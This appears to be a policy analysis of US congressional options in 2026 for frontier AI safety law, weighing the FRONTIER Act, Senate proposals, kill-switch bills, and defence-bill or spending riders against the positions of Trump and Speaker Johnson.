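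Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, wanted a committee markup in September and new language on containing AI systems. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that the request followed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

### The Senate proposals

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that was stricter in one respect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The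 senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text.

This proposal was the most promising because one sponsor, Thune, decides what reaches the Senate floor and another, Cruz, chairs the committee that would have to clear the bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who saw it as the only viable option before 2027. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December there was no public sign that the senators had agreed.

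S. 2938, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would bind developers more directly. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Energy Department, covering risks such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before deploying a covered system, and deploying one without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing hacking by groups of AI agents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter obtained by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

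| Proposal | Main duty on developers | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Public risk plans, audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the basis of H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | National standards intended to replace a patchwork | Introduced 23 July; no floor vote |
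| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Duty of care; the government could block a release | Would override them; extent unknown | No published text; talks stalled in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Federal testing before deployment | No general override | Introduced September 2025; no floor vote |

Other members proposed simpler rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also wanted to require one and to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Bernie Sanders planned a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills had a timetable for a vote.

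### What Trump and the Speaker have said

Trump came out against new rules in September, after several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

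These posts were not a formal veto threat against any bill, and they probably do not rule out every federal role. Only three months earlier, he had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. He would find it hard to describe a law that made such reviews permanent but kept them voluntary as strangling the industry, though he could much more easily attack one that allowed an official to stop a release.

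A rider would have to get past Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, before it faced a veto. He said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and that slowing AI would cause the country to lose its lead over China. Until January, no final defence text can reach the House floor without his approval.

### Which clauses could get through?

The table gives a judgement on each kind of clause, assuming negotiators put it in an NDAA or a large spending package while Trump is president.

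| Clause | Committees that would have to clear it | Chance of 60 Senate votes | Trump's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for federal testing, still voluntary | Senate Commerce, House Science | Good | Sign |
| Incident reporting | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce | Fair | Object, then probably sign |
| Mandatory testing of all frontier models | The same, plus the energy committees if the Energy Department runs it | Poor in 2026, fair in 2027 | Threaten a veto |
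| Power to block a release | The same, and probably the Judiciary Committees for court review | Poor | Threaten a veto; if it passed, rarely use the power |
| Preemption in exchange for federal duties | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, probably Judiciary | Depends on the duties | Sign if the duties are light |

A legal basis for testing is the easiest to pass, because committees in both chambers approved versions in 2024 and the administration has chosen to keep the centre. The remaining dispute is over which agency should do the testing. Trahan wants the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to be responsible for it, "out in the open where the public can see it". Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by authorising the existing centre and leaving other agencies' roles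 alone. This would be useful but would not bind any developer.

Incident reporting is probably the most achievable binding duty. California's law already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, so a federal duty would add little to their costs. It wouldn't let the government stop anyone from doing anything, and it fits the information-sharing that the Schiff–Banks antitrust exemption would permit. On the signing condition, the president is unlikely to veto the defence bill over a clause that affects him so little. But Trump could still get it removed before the bill reaches him by asking Republican leaders to leave it out, as he did with the GAIN AI Act.

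A narrower version of mandatory testing would suit a defence bill much better. Congress could require companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to submit their models for testing and report incidents. The Armed Services Committees could write this rule without another chair's permission. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the same four developers that the June draft would audit.

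Congress has used purchasing rules before to influence what suppliers do outside their government contracts. The fiscal 2019 NDAA barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A similar clause on AI could cover every frontier model a supplier releases. A developer could escape it by giving up government work, and a company with billions in other revenue might do so if testing became slow or intrusive. A purchasing rule would therefore bind most developers as long as it remained easy to comply with.

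The power to block a release has the worst prospects. It raises questions that negotiators are unlikely to settle well in a late-night deal, such as how long a block lasts, what evidence the government needs and whether a judge can see classified test results. It would also depend on officials who answer to the president. If Congress passed it over Trump's objection, his administration could approve every release, just as it chose not to enforce the TikTok ban. Duties that someone outside the federal government can enforce would hold up better, so the June draft's proposed role for state attorneys general is more important than it looks.

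Preemption is the only item on the list that Trump has asked for, so he might accept duties he dislikes in exchange for it. It would also lose Democratic votes. Maria Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and some safety groups oppose it even in the Obernolte–Trahan form. Hakeem Jeffries has been friendlier, citing Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI. A bargain may be possible, but the federal standard would have to be strict enough for Cantwell and light enough for Trump, and no published text has yet shown whether both could accept the same one.

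### Now or in the next Congress?

By December 2026, Congress had little time left to pass a binding frontier AI safety law as a rider. Kennedy had said in September that passing an AI bill was impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The defence negotiators had largely finished their text, and the Armed Services leaders had not publicly backed any of the four main proposals.

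The Democrats' victory in November also changed what each side can expect from waiting. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' liability for harm after they take control in January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the same shift in early December. Klobuchar therefore has less reason to accept broad preemption now, while Cruz and the industry have more reason to offer a deal because their terms will probably get worse.

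But Democrats will still need four Republican senators to reach 60. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy would be exactly enough, but they have backed three different plans. If Trump vetoed a standalone safety bill, an override would need eleven Republican senators and 290 House members. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Even this forecast may be too optimistic about a strict standard while Trump is in office.

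A safety clause would be harder for Trump to veto in December 2026 than in December 2027, because after a 2027 veto the same Congress could return in January and send him a bill without the clause. But for now Johnson and Thune control whether a clause reaches him. Democratic leaders will not control the agenda of an expiring Congress until December 2028, and by then they might prefer to wait a few weeks for a new president.

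A rough calculation with invented numbers can compare waiting for a strong law with accepting a weak clause now. Suppose an advocate of safety rules values a strong federal law at 100 and the status quo at 0, and thinks the strong law has a 15 per cent chance in the next Congress. Waiting is then worth 15. A weak clause now, such as incident reporting alone, is worth 20, but passing it might relieve some of the pressure to act and cut the strong law's chance to 10 per cent. If the strong law would replace the weak clause, taking the clause now is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, which is still better than waiting.

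Now suppose the weak clause comes with permanent preemption, and the loss of state laws is worth −30 to the advocate. The clause is then worth −10, and taking it is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the advocate should wait. A three-year limit might halve that loss to 15. Taking the clause would then be worth 14.5, about the same as waiting.

A reporting duty or a legal basis for testing is worth trying to attach to any available must-pass bill, since sponsors can try again if the attempt fails. A bargain over preemption is riskier because success could leave advocates worse off than failure. Supporters of strict federal duties would probably do better to negotiate that bargain in the next Congress, although the resulting text may have to wait for a different president.

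### What a spending clause could do

Spending bills will offer an earlier opening than the next NDAA. If Congress passes a stopgap that lasts into early 2027, Democratic leaders will help write any full-year bills that follow. The bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies matters most for AI because it funds NIST, where the government's AI testers work, and the Justice Department, whose task force sues states over their AI laws.

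The simplest step is to give the federal testing centre more money. The directions accompanying the fiscal 2024 spending law provided up to $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, which no statute mentioned at the time. A line in the bill itself would have firmer legal force. But one sentence in a spending bill could also halt the federal testing programme for a year by forbidding the centre to spend anything on testing frontier models. That is a good argument for giving the programme a permanent legal basis and outside support.

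A limitation rider could also bar money for suits against states. Such a rider would have kept the Justice Department out of xAI's case against Colorado, but xAI could still have sued. A second clause could stop the Commerce Department from withholding broadband money because of a state's AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission is funded by a different spending bill, so a clause covering its policy statement would have to go in that bill.

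All of these clauses would expire when the funding does. A state deciding whether to pass a strict AI law would know that the Justice Department might be free to sue the following year. The clauses would be most useful for temporarily protecting state laws while Congress argued about a federal one. They could not make a developer test or report anything, except as a condition of selling to the government.

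### Should defence negotiators write this law?

Critics of the rider route can fairly object that the NDAA's negotiators, who are experts on military matters such as ships and soldiers' pay, would be settling rules for a civilian industry in private and in a hurry. Any mistake they made could last for years.

The June draft, for example, contains a mistake that is easy to miss. It defines large developers by the previous year's revenue, so a well-funded startup could build one of the world's most capable models before selling anything and escape the heaviest duties. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company but might miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. A hearing might reveal such problems, but negotiators dealing with hundreds of other clauses might not notice them.

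The reply is that the ordinary process has not been working. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders that month (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), but Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

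Chris Lehane of OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI has an interest in a quick federal law that replaces stricter state ones, but safety advocates who fear a serious accident soon could make the same argument. Waiting for a perfect bill also leaves a few states and the companies themselves to set most developers' duties.

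The stalled bills don't by themselves justify using a rider. If Johnson and Trump oppose a duty on developers, they can keep it out of a defence bill as easily as they can deny it a separate vote. A rider helps most when a proposal has broad support but lacks floor time, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in December 2024. The 2024 bills on federal testing nearly fit that description, but the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan did not because the three senators had not agreed on it.

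The objection about haste also applies much more strongly to some candidates than to others. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act were public for months, so companies, unions and safety groups had time to criticise them. When Blackburn and Cruz published their compromise in 2025, outside lawyers found a serious flaw within hours. Nobody outside the talks and the groups consulted could check an unpublished Senate text for such flaws. Negotiators who want to put a frontier safety clause in a defence bill could release the wording a few weeks before the vote and give it an expiry date, as Congress did with the investment limits.
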